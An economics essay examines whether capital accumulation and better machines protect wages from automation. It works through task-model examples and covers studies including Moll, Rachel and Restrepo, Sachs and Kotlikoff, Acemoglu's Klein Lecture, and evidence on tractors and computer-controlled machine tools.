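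Caselli and Manning construct an example in which the average wage does fall. One group of workers makes consumer goods, another makes machines, and nobody can switch groups. A new technology makes machines much more valuable in producing consumer goods but does not improve the production of machines. Since the number of machine-makers and their methods stay the same, the capital stock cannot grow. The economy therefore stays in the short run of the earlier calculations, with rising demand for a fixed quantity of capital. The machine-makers gain, but the other workers can lose more than the machine-makers gain.

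The paper does not treat this example as plausible, and it cites data showing that investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods. The data are reassuring about past technology in general, but they do not establish what would happen if a particular technology needed machines that were hard to produce in large numbers.

The other assumptions can fail too. If robots required a rare material, the owners of its deposits could collect the gains, and if new technology weakened competition, firms could keep the gains through higher mark-ups. A rising interest rate would also divert income to capital. Caselli and Manning doubt that technology would raise the interest rate, because in most standard models it depends on the economy's growth rate and on how patient people are. Other economists have since questioned whether savers would supply so much capital without a higher return.

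### Some workers can still lose

A rise in the average wage can hide large losses. Restrepo gives the version of the formula for several groups of workers, assuming again that firms can obtain capital at a constant cost. Writing s_g for group g's share of total income and w_g for its wage, the wage changes satisfy:

sum over all groups of s_g·d ln w_g = productivity gain

Suppose the example economy's workers are clerks and carers, each group earning 30 per cent of total income, and machines take over only clerical tasks. Under the formula, the two wage changes, each multiplied by 0.30, must add up to the productivity gain of 2.0 per cent. Both wages could rise by 3.4 per cent, or carers' wages could rise by 10 per cent while clerks' wages fall by 3.3 per cent, with the same average change.

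The outcome depends on how easily clerks can become carers, because workers who can change jobs share their loss with other workers. Restrepo represents this with a "propagation matrix", a table showing how much a fall in demand for one group lowers the wages of every other group.

Caselli and Manning reach the same conclusion for workers who choose an occupation at the start of their careers. When people can enter any occupation freely, relative wages stay constant, so all wages rise together. They note that employment across occupations has changed enormously over time while relative wages have changed much less, which suggests that free choice is a fair approximation in the long run. Older workers, such as a fifty-year-old clerk, are less able to change occupations. For these workers, they propose taxing the workers who gain and compensating those who lose, which would not require a tax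 on robots.

### Why the labour share does not recover with the wage

In the example, new investment raises the wage from 1.095 to 1.220, but the labour share stays at 0.55. At an elasticity of one, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do, and investment does not change that fraction.

The result differs at other elasticities. The following table repeats the experiment, with the same productivities and the same five tasks in a hundred:

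| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share before | Just after automation | Rental rate back at its old level | Final change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% | 65% | +6.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 55% | +3.8% |
| 2 | 55% | 53% | 49% | +2.1% |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, investment restores more than half of the income share that labour lost to automation, while with an elasticity of 2 it raises capital's share further. Most estimates are below one, so a partial recovery is more likely.

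The recovery is never complete in this economy. When the rental rate returns to its old level, each machine task costs the same and takes the same fraction of spending as it did at the start. But machines now do 45 of every 100 tasks instead of 40, and the spending on those five additional tasks used to go to wages.

### Did capital accumulation lower the labour share?

Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) for the view that capital accumulation caused the decline in the labour share. They suggest that the causation may run the other way. Automation lowers the labour share and raises the return to capital, and people accumulate more capital in response. If the elasticity is below one, this accumulation makes the decline smaller.

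If the capital stock in the example grew by 27 per cent and machines took over no new tasks, the labour share would rise from 69 to 74 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. It would stay at 60 per cent at an elasticity of one, and fall from 55 to 52 per cent at an elasticity of 2. So in this model Piketty's explanation works only if the elasticity is above one, which most studies do not find.

Capital accumulation alone and automation would both increase the capital stock and reduce the labour share, so the return to capital is a better way to distinguish them. Accumulation alone lowers the rental rate of capital, whereas automation raises it until new investment brings it back down.

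One version of Piketty's view avoids the problem with the elasticity. Ray and Mookherjee, in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*, argue that accumulation itself leads to automation, because a person can keep buying machines indefinitely but cannot copy herself. As capital accumulates, production shifts steadily towards machines and labour's share of income falls towards zero, though real wages may still rise forever.

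In the task model, capital accumulation can lead firms to switch from people to machines in tasks that machines can do but people still do more cheaply. Accumulation raises wages and lowers the rental rate of capital, so at some point firms switch. Restrepo includes this switching in his measure of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is therefore higher than the elasticity between tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude it by assuming that firms already use machines wherever machines can do the work.

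The dispute is therefore partly about how many tasks firms could automate but won't until labour becomes more expensive. Capital accumulation mostly protects workers if there are few such tasks, but if there are many, it can also lead firms to automate some of them. Acemoglu (2025) gives a model in which a higher saving rate can even lower wages at first and slow their later growth.

### A current case: AI in an open economy

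A small country that borrows freely from abroad comes closest to meeting the theorem's assumption about the rental rate, because its firms rent capital at a world price that their own demand is too small to affect. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption and national accounts for 2023 to study automation by artificial intelligence in the European Union.

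The model has a private sector, in which capital does about 54 per cent of tasks, and a public-service sector (including schools and hospitals), in which it does 22 per cent. In the main scenario, these shares rise by 5 and 2.5 percentage points respectively, and using a machine for a newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less than using a worker. The scenario is not a forecast but illustrates what automation on this scale would do.

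| | Capital at a fixed world rental rate | Fixed capital stock |
|---|---|---|
| Rental rate | 0.158 | about 0.17 |
| Wage | +2.8% | −9 to −10% |

With a fixed world rental rate, output grows by 12 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent. Since the rental rate does not change, the capital stock must also grow by 23 per cent. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points even though every worker earns more.

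If the capital stock is fixed, the wage falls, as it did in the example economy, and the saving on an automated task shrinks from 20 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent. When Bastani and colleagues automate ten percentage points of private-sector tasks instead of five, the change is not possible with a fixed stock, because machines would no longer be cheaper than people.

The assumption of a world rental rate is reasonable for Luxembourg but less so for the European Union as a whole. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that if many economies automated at once, their combined demand could raise the world rate. The rise of 2.8 per cent is therefore probably too high for AI, which firms in many countries are adopting at the same time.

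Foreign capital raises wages as much as domestic capital, but the income from it goes to foreign owners. If foreigners financed all the additional machines, EU residents' income would rise only through higher wages, and by far less than the 12 per cent rise in output.

The EU taxes labour income at about 37 per cent and capital income at about 20 per cent, so when labour's share of income falls, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If public services expand with demand, the deficit increases by nearly 1 per cent of value added. If governments instead hold the quantity of services constant, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent, because the economy grows faster than their cost. If foreigners own all the new capital and governments tax only residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 per cent of value added in both cases.

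### How long the adjustment takes

Neither study estimates how long wages take to recover. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading the fixed capital stock as the short run and the world rental rate as the long run, but they do not model the years in between. Those years matter a great deal to workers, because their wages are several per cent lower at first and higher only later.

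Suppose the example economy automates its five tasks at once, and its capital stock then grows 2 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would. The wage returns to its old level after about 8 years, and the rental rate after about 12. If capital grows only 1 point faster, these times double. In an economy such as the United States, where capital is worth about three years' output, each additional point of capital growth requires new investment equal to 3 per cent of annual output, on top of replacing worn-out machines.

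Automation has usually been gradual, however, which gives investment time to keep up. Bastani and colleagues estimate that labour shares have historically fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, automating 5 per cent of tasks would take 25 to 50 years. The capital stock would have to grow only 0.5 to 1 percentage points a year faster to end up 27 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. This would take extra investment of 1.5 to 3 per cent of output a year, and wages might never fall noticeably.

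If AI automated the same tasks in five years, capital would have to grow almost 5 per cent a year faster, and that extra growth would take about 15 per cent of output every year. With less investment, the rental rate would still be above its old level after five years, and capital owners would still be receiving part of the gain that goes to workers under the theorem.

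## When more capital does not protect wages

In the example economy, the wage ends 3.8 per cent higher only because the capital stock grows by 27 per cent, which is enough to bring the rental rate back to its old level. If capital grows by only 10 per cent, the rental rate stays 8.4 per cent above its old level and the wage ends 2.9 per cent below its starting point, even though output is 6 per cent higher.

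How much capital grows depends on the capital supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental rate rises by 1 per cent. The table shows the results for several elasticities, using the same example in which machines take over five more tasks in every hundred.

| Capital supply elasticity | Growth in capital | Final rental rate | Final wage |
|---|---|---|---|
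| 0 | 0% | +14.2% | −6.9% |
| 1.2 | 10% | +8.4% | −2.9% |
| 3.5 | 17% | +4.6% | 0.0% |
| 5.75 | 20% | +3.2% | +1.1% |
| Unlimited | 27% | 0.0% | +3.8% |

The theorem that automation must raise the average wage applies only to the last row. In this economy, workers avoid a loss only if the elasticity is at least 3.5. In the European model of Bastani and colleagues, wages also depend on capital supply, rising at one extreme and falling at the other.

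If automation continues year after year, saving has to keep up with it to prevent wages from falling. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives a saving rate above which wages rise and below which they fall. This threshold is higher when displacement exceeds the productivity effect by a wider margin, and when the economy has more capital relative to output. At the example's baseline prices, automating one task in a hundred lowers the wage by about 1.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more capital raises it by 0.4 per cent. Capital must therefore grow by a little over 3 per cent to hold the wage steady, which is much easier when automation is gradual.

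### Fortunes that do not last

The usual argument for an unlimited elasticity assumes a family that plans for an infinite future and has a discount rate, ρ, which measures its impatience. Whenever capital earns more than ρ, the family saves more until the return falls back to ρ. In an economy without long-run growth, automation can therefore raise the return only temporarily.

In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) add a probability p that a household loses all its wealth in any given year and starts again with only its wages. This "dissipation shock" represents several events that break up fortunes, such as an heir spending the inheritance or a family business failing.

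Between shocks, a household's total wealth grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, where r is the return to wealth. Total wealth here includes the value of future wages, w/r, as well as the household's assets. The parameter σ measures how much people dislike shifting consumption between years, so a high σ means that they need a large reward to postpone spending. In the long run, the economy's new saving must replace the wealth that dissipates:

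(r − ρ)/σ × (K + wL/r) = pK

Rearranging gives the return:

r − ρ = pσ × rK/(rK + wL) = pσα_net

The last term, α_net, is the net capital share, or capital's share of income after depreciation. If p is zero, the return equals ρ whatever the technology. Automation permanently raises the return if p is positive, because it raises the net capital share. Every household once had nothing but its wages, so all capital comes from saving since then. When production relies more on capital, households have to build it up faster, and they do so only for a higher return.

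Moll and colleagues set p at 4.5 per cent, so that a household loses its wealth once every 22 years on average, and σ at 2, which makes pσ 9 percentage points. They model enough automation to raise the gross capital share from 34.5 to 43 per cent, as happened in American data between 1980 and 2014. Their figures imply that the net capital share rises from about 0.23 to 0.31. This raises the return by 9 × 0.08, or 0.7 points, from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent.

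A rise of one percentage point in the rental rate of capital can cancel the whole productivity gain, which is only 2.5 per cent in this simulation. The rental rate starts at 11.5 per cent, including depreciation, so the rise makes capital almost 9 per cent more expensive. With a capital share of 34.5 per cent, firms' costs go up by 3 per cent, which is more than the productivity gain, so wages have to fall. As the capital share grows, an even smaller rise in the rental rate is enough to lower wages.

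In the simulation, output rises by 11 per cent, but automation leaves the average wage 3 per cent lower in 2020 and 1 per cent lower in the long run. The capital–output ratio rises by 15 per cent, but it would have had to rise by 25 per cent to keep the rental rate unchanged. Without dissipation shocks, the same automation eventually raises the average wage.

Moll and colleagues find that the average wage falls mainly because their machines save less than those in the example economy. People cost 30 per cent more than machines in the newly automated tasks, compared with 50 per cent more in the example. Capital still responds substantially to returns in their calibration. One extra percentage point of return increases capital by roughly half, and they think much of the evidence points to a weaker response. At a rental rate of 11.5 per cent, their calibration implies an elasticity of about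 5.75, which would leave the wage in the example economy 1.1 per cent higher. Imperfect capital supply is therefore most dangerous for wages when it coincides with so-so technologies.

Changes in wages also differ widely between workers, even though the average stays nearly constant. In a fuller version of the model, Moll and colleagues spread the automation across wage levels according to how much routine work people do. Wages fall for everyone below the 80th percentile, by 10 per cent at the 25th, and rise by 7 per cent at the 95th. This calibration attributes the entire fall in the American labour share to the automation of routine jobs. Moll and colleagues recognise that other forces contributed, so their figures are estimates of what automation on that scale would have done, and probably overstate its actual effect.

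### Returns since 1980 and the fall in safe interest rates

The long-run real return on safe assets in the United States fell by about 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020, although one might expect interest rates to have risen if automation has raised the return to wealth.

Moll and colleagues reply that the safe rate is the wrong measure. They attribute most of its decline to demographic change, a glut of foreign saving and slower productivity growth. Business capital is riskier than government bonds and pays more, and its return rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. Reis (2025), in *The Four R-stars*, also separates the yield on safe government bonds from the return that inputs earn in production, and finds that they followed different trends in the 25 years before the pandemic.

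A falling safe rate can even raise the return to wealth, because rich investors borrow. Moll and colleagues estimate that investors at the top hold about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. If this capital earns 6.5 per cent and the safe rate falls from 3 per cent to zero, the return to their wealth rises from 7.55 to 8.45 per cent, because borrowing the other 30 cents no longer costs anything. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since the 1980s.

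They also report a larger rise, of 1.5 to 3.5 points, in the "return gap", which is the return to wealth minus both ρ and σ times the economy's growth rate. The gap matters for how fast large fortunes outgrow average incomes, but it is less useful for wages because much of its rise comes from slower growth. Trend growth fell by about 1.2 points, which alone adds about 2.4 points to the gap when σ is 2. The rise of 1 to 2 points in the return on business capital is better evidence about wages, because firms face that return when they decide whether to hire people or rent machines.

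That rise fits the theory, but automation may not have caused it. Economists measure the return by dividing capital income by the cost of replacing the capital, so the measured return includes profits from weak competition. In the model of Moll and colleagues, higher mark-ups and lower capital taxes raise returns in the same way as automation.

The supply of saving has also changed. Rachel (2025) points out that any explanation of the fall in the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, must also account for the doubling of wealth relative to GDP. More wealth at a lower safe return suggests that people became more willing to save for reasons unrelated to automation. This saving would have supported wages to the extent that it financed machines and buildings rather than just pushing up the prices of existing assets.

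According to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), the surge in interest rates in the first half of the 2020s has apparently reversed the earlier decline in the safe rate. This weakens the simplest form of the objection, but it is not evidence for the theory, because automation can move the safe rate in either direction in the model of Moll and colleagues.

### When the workers who lose are also the savers

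In the model of Moll and colleagues, a higher return always leads to more capital. But the people who receive the higher return may not be the people who save. If savings come out of wages, a fall in wages can shrink the capital stock.

Suppose that in the example economy young workers save a fixed fraction of their wages, that these savings are the only source of capital, and that machines last for one generation. Automation first lowers the wage by 6.9 per cent. The young then save 6.9 per cent less, so the next generation works with fewer machines and earns 9.9 per cent less than before automation. The wage keeps falling, by smaller steps, until it is 12.3 per cent below its starting point. The rental rate is then 23 per cent higher, but the young still save the same fraction of their wages. Output ends up 4 per cent lower despite the better technology.

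Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012) develop this idea in a richer model in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*. Everyone lives for two periods. The young are unskilled and save half their wages, which they invest in machines and their own training. The old own the machines, have the skills and spend everything they receive. When machines improve, income shifts from the young, who save, to the old, who do not.

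Whether better machines lower the unskilled wage depends on two elasticities of substitution. The first is between machines and unskilled workers, and the second is between skilled workers and what machines and unskilled workers produce together. The unskilled wage falls if the first elasticity, multiplied by skilled workers' share of income, exceeds the second. If that share is 0.4 and the second elasticity is one, the first would have to be above 2.5 for the wage to fall.

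In their numerical illustration, machines and unskilled workers are perfect substitutes, so the condition always holds. Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive:

| | Before | On arrival | Next generation | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Machines and skills | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| Output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 27.72 | 22.66 |

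Output almost triples at first, then loses most of that gain as the stock of machines and skills shrinks. The generation that is old when the improvement arrives does extremely well, but every later generation is worse off than if the machines had never improved.

In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, the second fall in the wage, from 2.53 to 2.03, comes from a change in what people save for. They put more of their savings into machines, which compete with the young, and less into skills, which make the young more valuable. They keep shifting until both investments earn the same return, and when machines and workers are perfect substitutes, this fixes the wage however much people save. Sachs and Kotlikoff say that lower saving pushes wages down further, but their results don't support this. The wage stops falling at 2.03 while the capital stock is still shrinking. In a second version, where savers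 foresee the improvement, the wage drops to 2.03 immediately, before total saving has fallen. Lower saving reduces wages only if machines and workers are imperfect substitutes across the economy, as they are in the example economy.

Rather than blocking the machines, Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government take about a fifth of them from the old generation that enjoys the windfall, keep them in operation and pay the income to the young. The wage is still 2.03, but the transfers more than make up for it, so all generations end up better off than before the improvement.

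Later models show how much the result depends on its assumptions. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find that harm to young and future workers is more likely when the saving rate is low. For some parameter values, small improvements in robots make people worse off while large ones make them better off in the long run. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also has two generations, but in its baseline, AI capital replaces people in particular tasks while complementing labour in the economy as a whole, and technological progress raises wages.

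The most pessimistic assumption is that owners of capital spend everything. Moll and colleagues mention research suggesting that people with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. Automation that moves income towards such people would increase the supply of capital and partly offset the rise in returns.

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) presents a model in which automation can lower or raise the long-run capital stock, depending on who gains. The stock falls if automation hurts low-skilled workers badly, makes it harder for them to become skilled, makes older equipment obsolete and concentrates its profits in few households. It grows if productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader. A rough comparison with American data places the economy near the boundary between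 the two cases. However, Bayraktar describes the first case as a stress test and chose several of its values for that purpose, so the comparison is too uncertain to show which case applies.

### When more capital leads to more automation

Even abundant saving may not protect workers if it changes the technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, begins from the standard result that more capital never lowers the wage (dw/dK ≥ 0) as long as technology is fixed. But when capital is plentiful, inventors have more reason to develop methods that use a lot of it. If θ stands for the extent of automation, the full effect of capital on the wage is:

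dw/dK = ∂w/∂K + (∂w/∂θ) × (dθ/dK)

The first term is the gain from having more machines to work with. The second is the effect of the additional automation that more capital leads to. If automation lowers the wage and responds strongly enough to capital, the total is negative.

A simple case uses the production function Y = (1−θ)·K^θ·L^(1−θ). The exponent θ is capital's share of income, and the factor (1−θ) in front represents a cost of automating more. A separate technology supplier chooses the θ that makes output largest, which turns out to satisfy 1−θ = 1/ln k, where k is capital per worker. The wage is (1−θ)²·k^θ. Putting numbers into these formulas gives:

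| Capital per worker | Capital's share, θ | Wage | Wage if θ had stayed at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| 5 | 38% | 0.710 | 0.815 |
| 7.4 | 50% | 0.680 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.694 | 0.988 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.820 | 1.199 |

When capital per worker rises from 4 to 5, the wage falls by 7 per cent because capital's share rises from 28 to 38 per cent. With unchanged technology, the wage would have risen by 6 per cent. Once capital's share exceeds one half, more capital raises the wage again, because less work is left to displace and the direct gain is larger.

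The cut-off of one half comes from the particular formula, and Acemoglu says he chose the factor in front to focus on the more interesting case. Real economies, where capital's share is below one half, are therefore not necessarily in the range where more capital lowers wages.

The induced automation is harmful here because it barely raises productivity. The supplier increases θ until a little more automation would add nothing to output, so the last step only moves income from labour to capital. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, by contrast, technical limits hold automation back, and each newly automated task lowers costs. The threat to wages from capital-induced automation therefore depends partly on whether firms lack machines that can do the work or already have designs that are barely worth using.

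More capital can also lower the wage only if firms don't choose their own technology along with their workers and machines, or if one firm's choices have side effects on others. The first case arises, for example, when a technology company designs machines for everyone. Both cases are common in practice, so this condition is less restrictive than the need for a strong automation response with small productivity gains.

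Acemoglu then adds economic growth. Inventors can now also make workers more productive in the work they still do, which raises wages year after year. When people start saving a larger fraction of their income, capital becomes more abundant and automation increases. Labour then matters less in production, so inventors gain less from making workers more productive and do less of it. Within the range where more capital lowers the wage, the extra saving immediately puts the wage below the path it would otherwise have followed and permanently slows its growth. The wage itself may not fall, because workers' productivity is still growing. In the standard growth model, the same increase in saving leaves wages permanently higher.

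### What the long record can settle

Through much of the twentieth century, capital per worker and wages rose together in the industrialised countries. Acemoglu accepts that a simple negative effect of capital on wages cannot explain this. His growth model can, because in it rising labour productivity raises wages even while extra capital holds them back. The historical record makes it hard to believe that accumulating capital usually makes workers poorer, but it does not show whether wages would have grown faster with less capital and less automation. To find out, economists would need to observe what happens to technology and wages when capital becomes unexpectedly abundant, which Acemoglu leaves to future research.

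*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) is more optimistic. Its estimates suggest that the labour share in all twelve industrialised economies studied is above the level that would maximise wages. If so, a technology that lowered the share would raise wages, and the second term in Acemoglu's equation would be positive. The estimates assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too.

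Tax breaks that make investment cheaper provide a more direct test. In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues used confidential census data to compare American manufacturing plants before and after such tax breaks. Investment and employment rose, but wages and productivity did not. They conclude that capital and production workers are complements in modern manufacturing, and that the tax breaks did not lead plants to replace workers with machines.

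This is good evidence against the idea that cheaper capital automatically leads factories to replace workers with machines. It is weaker evidence against Acemoglu's argument, which is about which machines inventors develop when capital is abundant across the economy. A comparison between plants cannot detect that response if the new machines become available to all of them. The lack of wage growth is also hard to interpret, because a single plant can often hire more workers at the going wage.

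## Better machines in tasks already automated

So far, investors in the example economy have added capital by building more of the same machines, but much real investment replaces old machines with better ones. Restrepo's examples are a factory that swaps its steam engine for an electric motor and a firm that buys faster cranes and conveyors. This is the deepening of automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo expect to raise demand for labour.

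When a port installs its first crane, the crane displaces dockers who used to carry cargo. Replacing it with a faster crane makes unloading cheaper, which is a productivity effect, but has no displacement effect because the new crane does the same task as the old one.

### The wage gain from a better machine

Let m stand for I−N+1, the fraction of tasks that machines do, so that people do the fraction 1−m. In the output equation with an elasticity of one, machine productivity γM enters through the term B, whose logarithm adds up ln γM(i) over the machine tasks. If γM rises by 1 per cent in all of these tasks, output therefore rises by m per cent. The wage is (1−m)·Y/L, and the improvement changes neither m nor L, so the wage rises by the same percentage as output:

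d ln W = d ln(Y/L) = (I−N+1)·d ln γM

Better machines in tasks already automated don't take tasks from people, so the wage equation here lacks the negative term, −1/(N−I), that it had for automation. The wage gain is larger when machines already do more of the work. A 1 per cent improvement in the machines raises the wage by 0.45 per cent if they do 45 of every hundred tasks, but by only 0.10 per cent if they do 10.

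Automating five more tasks in every hundred lowered the wage in the example from 1.176 to 1.095. Machines would have to become 17 per cent more productive to restore the wage without new investment. The labour share would stay at 0.55, because workers would not regain any of the automated tasks.

The capital stock also had to grow by 17 per cent to restore the old wage. The figures match because machine productivity and the capital stock affect output only through their product, γM·K. For workers, it makes no difference whether a firm has 17 per cent more machines or machines that each do 17 per cent more. For the owners it does:

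| After automation | 17% more machines | Machines 17% more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.138 | 2.138 |
| Wage | 1.176 | 1.176 |
| Labour share | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rental rate of one unit of capital | 0.820 | 0.962 |
| Cost of one unit of a machine task | 0.820 | 0.820 |

Additional machines lower the rental rate from the 0.896 it reached just after automation, whereas better machines raise it and so attract further investment.

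If investors add capital until the rental rate is back where it was before the improvement, the wage gains more. The whole productivity gain, s_K·d ln γM, then goes to wages:

d ln W = (s_K/s_L)·d ln γM

With shares of 0.45 and 0.55, the wage now rises by 0.82 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement, instead of 0.45 per cent. The extra 0.37 percentage points come from the capital that the improvement attracts.

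Improving machines in tasks already automated also spreads gains more evenly than automating new tasks does. In Restrepo's model with many groups of workers, automation can lower the wages of people who lose tasks and cannot easily move to other ones. Better machines can raise every group's wage by the same percentage, even if nobody can change jobs, as long as spending does not shift between industries and all groups benefit equally from higher output.

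### Why the labour share can rise

At elasticities other than one, with labour's productivity set to 1, the output equation becomes:

Y = [m^(1/ε)·(γM·K)^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−m)^(1/ε)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is also the elasticity between capital and labour as long as the boundary between machine tasks and human tasks stays fixed. The wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output:

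W = ((1−m)·Y/L)^(1/ε)

A 1 per cent improvement in machines still raises output by s_K per cent. Since m and L do not change, the wage rises by 1/ε times as much as output. The labour share is W·L/Y, so its percentage change is the wage change minus the output change:

d ln W = (s_K/ε)·d ln γM

d ln s_L = s_K·(1/ε − 1)·d ln γM

The next table applies a 10 per cent improvement to the newly automated economy, with the capital stock fixed.

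| Elasticity of substitution | Change in output | Change in wage | Labour share before | Labour share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +3.8% | +7.7% | 60% | 62% |
| 1 | +4.4% | +4.4% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | +4.7% | +2.3% | 53% | 51% |

Suppose a car maker's welding robots improve. Each car still needs about the same number of welds, so the firm spends less on welding, and a larger share of each car's price pays for design, sales and other work that people do. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If it were above one, the firm would use so much more welding that its spending on machines would rise.

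Restrepo writes at one point that better machines reduce the labour share when the elasticity is below one. This looks like a slip, because both his discussion of cheaper automated tasks a few pages earlier and Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula imply that the labour share rises in this case.

Most estimates of the elasticity are between 0.5 and 1, so deepening should usually raise the labour share a little, but reversing the effect of automation this way takes a large improvement in machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the five tasks lowered the labour share from 69 to 60 per cent. With a fixed capital stock, machines would have to become 51 per cent more productive to bring it back to 69 per cent. Wages would recover much sooner, and by that point would be 19 per cent higher than before automation.

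### Motors and tractors

Pure deepening is hard to find in history. Even electric motors, which replaced another source of power, also took some work from people. In older factories a central drive powered all the machines, which limited where they could stand, and porters had to carry parts around the building. Electric motors let owners arrange machines in the order of production, so they needed fewer porters and more people to install and repair equipment. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, cite research which found that factory electrification raised output per worker substantially and increased total employment. The growth in employment is the combined result of all these changes.

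Acemoglu and Restrepo use the tractor as an example from farming. Horses had already taken over the heavy pulling from people, and tractors then replaced the horses. Farms became more productive, yet farm employment fell. The usual explanation is that people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Bessen makes the same argument about the later demand for cloth and steel.

In the task model, inelastic demand is not quite enough to explain the loss of farm jobs. Restrepo's formula for employment in an industry loses its displacement term when machines improve without taking over new tasks:

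% change in employment = (η − ε) × % fall in unit cost

Suppose better machinery lowers the cost of food by 10 per cent and the elasticity of demand for food, η, is 0.2. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ε, is 0.5, farm employment falls by 3 per cent. If farms cannot substitute between ploughing, sowing and harvesting, ε is zero and employment rises by 2 per cent, because farms grow 2 per cent more food and need 2 per cent more of every human task.

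A tractor pulled harder than a horse, let its driver plough a larger area in a day, and removed the work of feeding, harnessing and grooming horses. If output per farm worker doubles and η is 0.2, Bessen's rule implies that farm employment falls by 43 per cent. Deepening alone would produce a far smaller fall, so most of the jobs that tractors eliminated probably disappeared because each acre needed fewer hours of work. The general wage could still rise, because households could spend their savings from cheaper food on the products of other industries.

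### Computer-controlled machine tools

Machine tools such as lathes, drills and milling machines cut or bend metal into parts. For most of their history, a trained operator guided them by hand with wheels and levers. Numerical control replaced the operator's movements with a program. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite the change from punched-card models to computerised ones in the 1970s as an example of the deepening of automation. The new machines did the same tasks as the old ones and so, in the economists' view, displaced few additional workers.

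This describes a factory that already had numerically controlled tools, but few factories had them. According to Boustan and colleagues, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first such tool in the early 1950s for the US Air Force, which needed very precise helicopter parts. The early models were so expensive that hardly anyone outside the aircraft industry bought them. Japanese firms developed cheaper designs in the late 1960s, and microprocessors lowered the cost again in the mid-1970s. Most factories therefore went straight from hand-operated tools to computer-controlled ones, and for them the change automated a task that people had done. In a later review, Restrepo also lists these machines under automation and writes that they eliminated the need for machine operators.

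Boustan and colleagues estimate how computer-controlled tools affected seven American metalworking industries. They start from a 1958 survey of the tools each industry owned. A quarter of the lathes that Japan exported were computer-controlled in 1975 and 95 per cent were in 1985, whereas grinding machines were harder to automate and changed later. Industries that relied on lathes were therefore exposed earlier than those that relied on grinders. They measure the spread of the technology through exports from Japan, Germany and Italy, so that American demand has less influence on the measure.

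In 1990 the aircraft industry was about 10 percentage points more exposed than the car industry. A difference of this size goes with the following changes:

| Outcome | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Annual capital spending | +15% |
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Labour share | −1.6 points |
| Production workers | −11% |
| All workers | −6%, not statistically significant |

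The labour share fell, as the task model predicts for automation. With an elasticity below one, deepening alone would have raised it. However, this result is the weakest, because the link between the new tools and the labour share disappears once Boustan and colleagues control for the make-up of the workforce or for competition from imports. The more exposed industries also began with higher labour shares and converged with the others over several decades, which may have had other causes.

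The loss of production jobs is firmer evidence of displacement, because it appears in every version of the analysis. For the same difference in exposure, employment of people with no more than a high school education fell by 14 to 21 per cent, while employment of college graduates rose by 19 per cent. Some of the graduate jobs probably came from programming and maintaining the machines, so new tasks also offset part of the displacement.

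The effect on total employment is less certain. The 2022 version of the paper, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment rose. The 2024 revision found that employment fell slightly in the exposed industries and barely changed in the surrounding areas. The abstract of Boustan and colleagues' published 2025 version mentions higher productivity and fewer production jobs but gives no result for total employment.

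Many people who lost metalworking jobs found others nearby. In areas more exposed to computer-controlled tools, employment grew in other kinds of manufacturing and, for men, in wholesale and retail trade. Union members largely kept their jobs, and some workers went back to college. Boustan and colleagues place these tools between electrification, which added jobs, and industrial robots, which reduced employment in the United States. Their results suggest that the tools were not mainly a case of deepening.

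### When better machines take over more tasks

The formulas for deepening leave out tasks that machines could do but people still do more cheaply. Capital accumulation and better machines can each lead firms to automate such tasks. Firms automate up to the task where a person and a machine cost the same, W/γL = R/γM. An improvement in all machines moves that boundary into further tasks, so it both deepens automation and displaces workers from the newly automated tasks.

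Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the wage still rises when better machines also lead firms to automate more tasks, a case they rule out in their main model. Automating these additional tasks adds almost nothing to output, because people and machines could do them at about the same cost. Output rises because machines improve at the tasks they already did. Displacement cannot outweigh this gain, because each task that firms automate makes labour cheaper and capital more expensive, until people are again the cheaper choice for the next task.

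The wage formula s_K/ε still holds if ε is Restrepo's wider elasticity, which adds this switching to the substitution between tasks. Suppose switching and substitution each contribute one to the elasticity in the newly automated economy, for a total of 2. A 1 per cent improvement in machines leads firms to automate a further 0.12 per cent of all tasks. Output still rises by 0.45 per cent, but the wage rises by only 0.22 per cent and the labour share falls by 0.12 percentage points.

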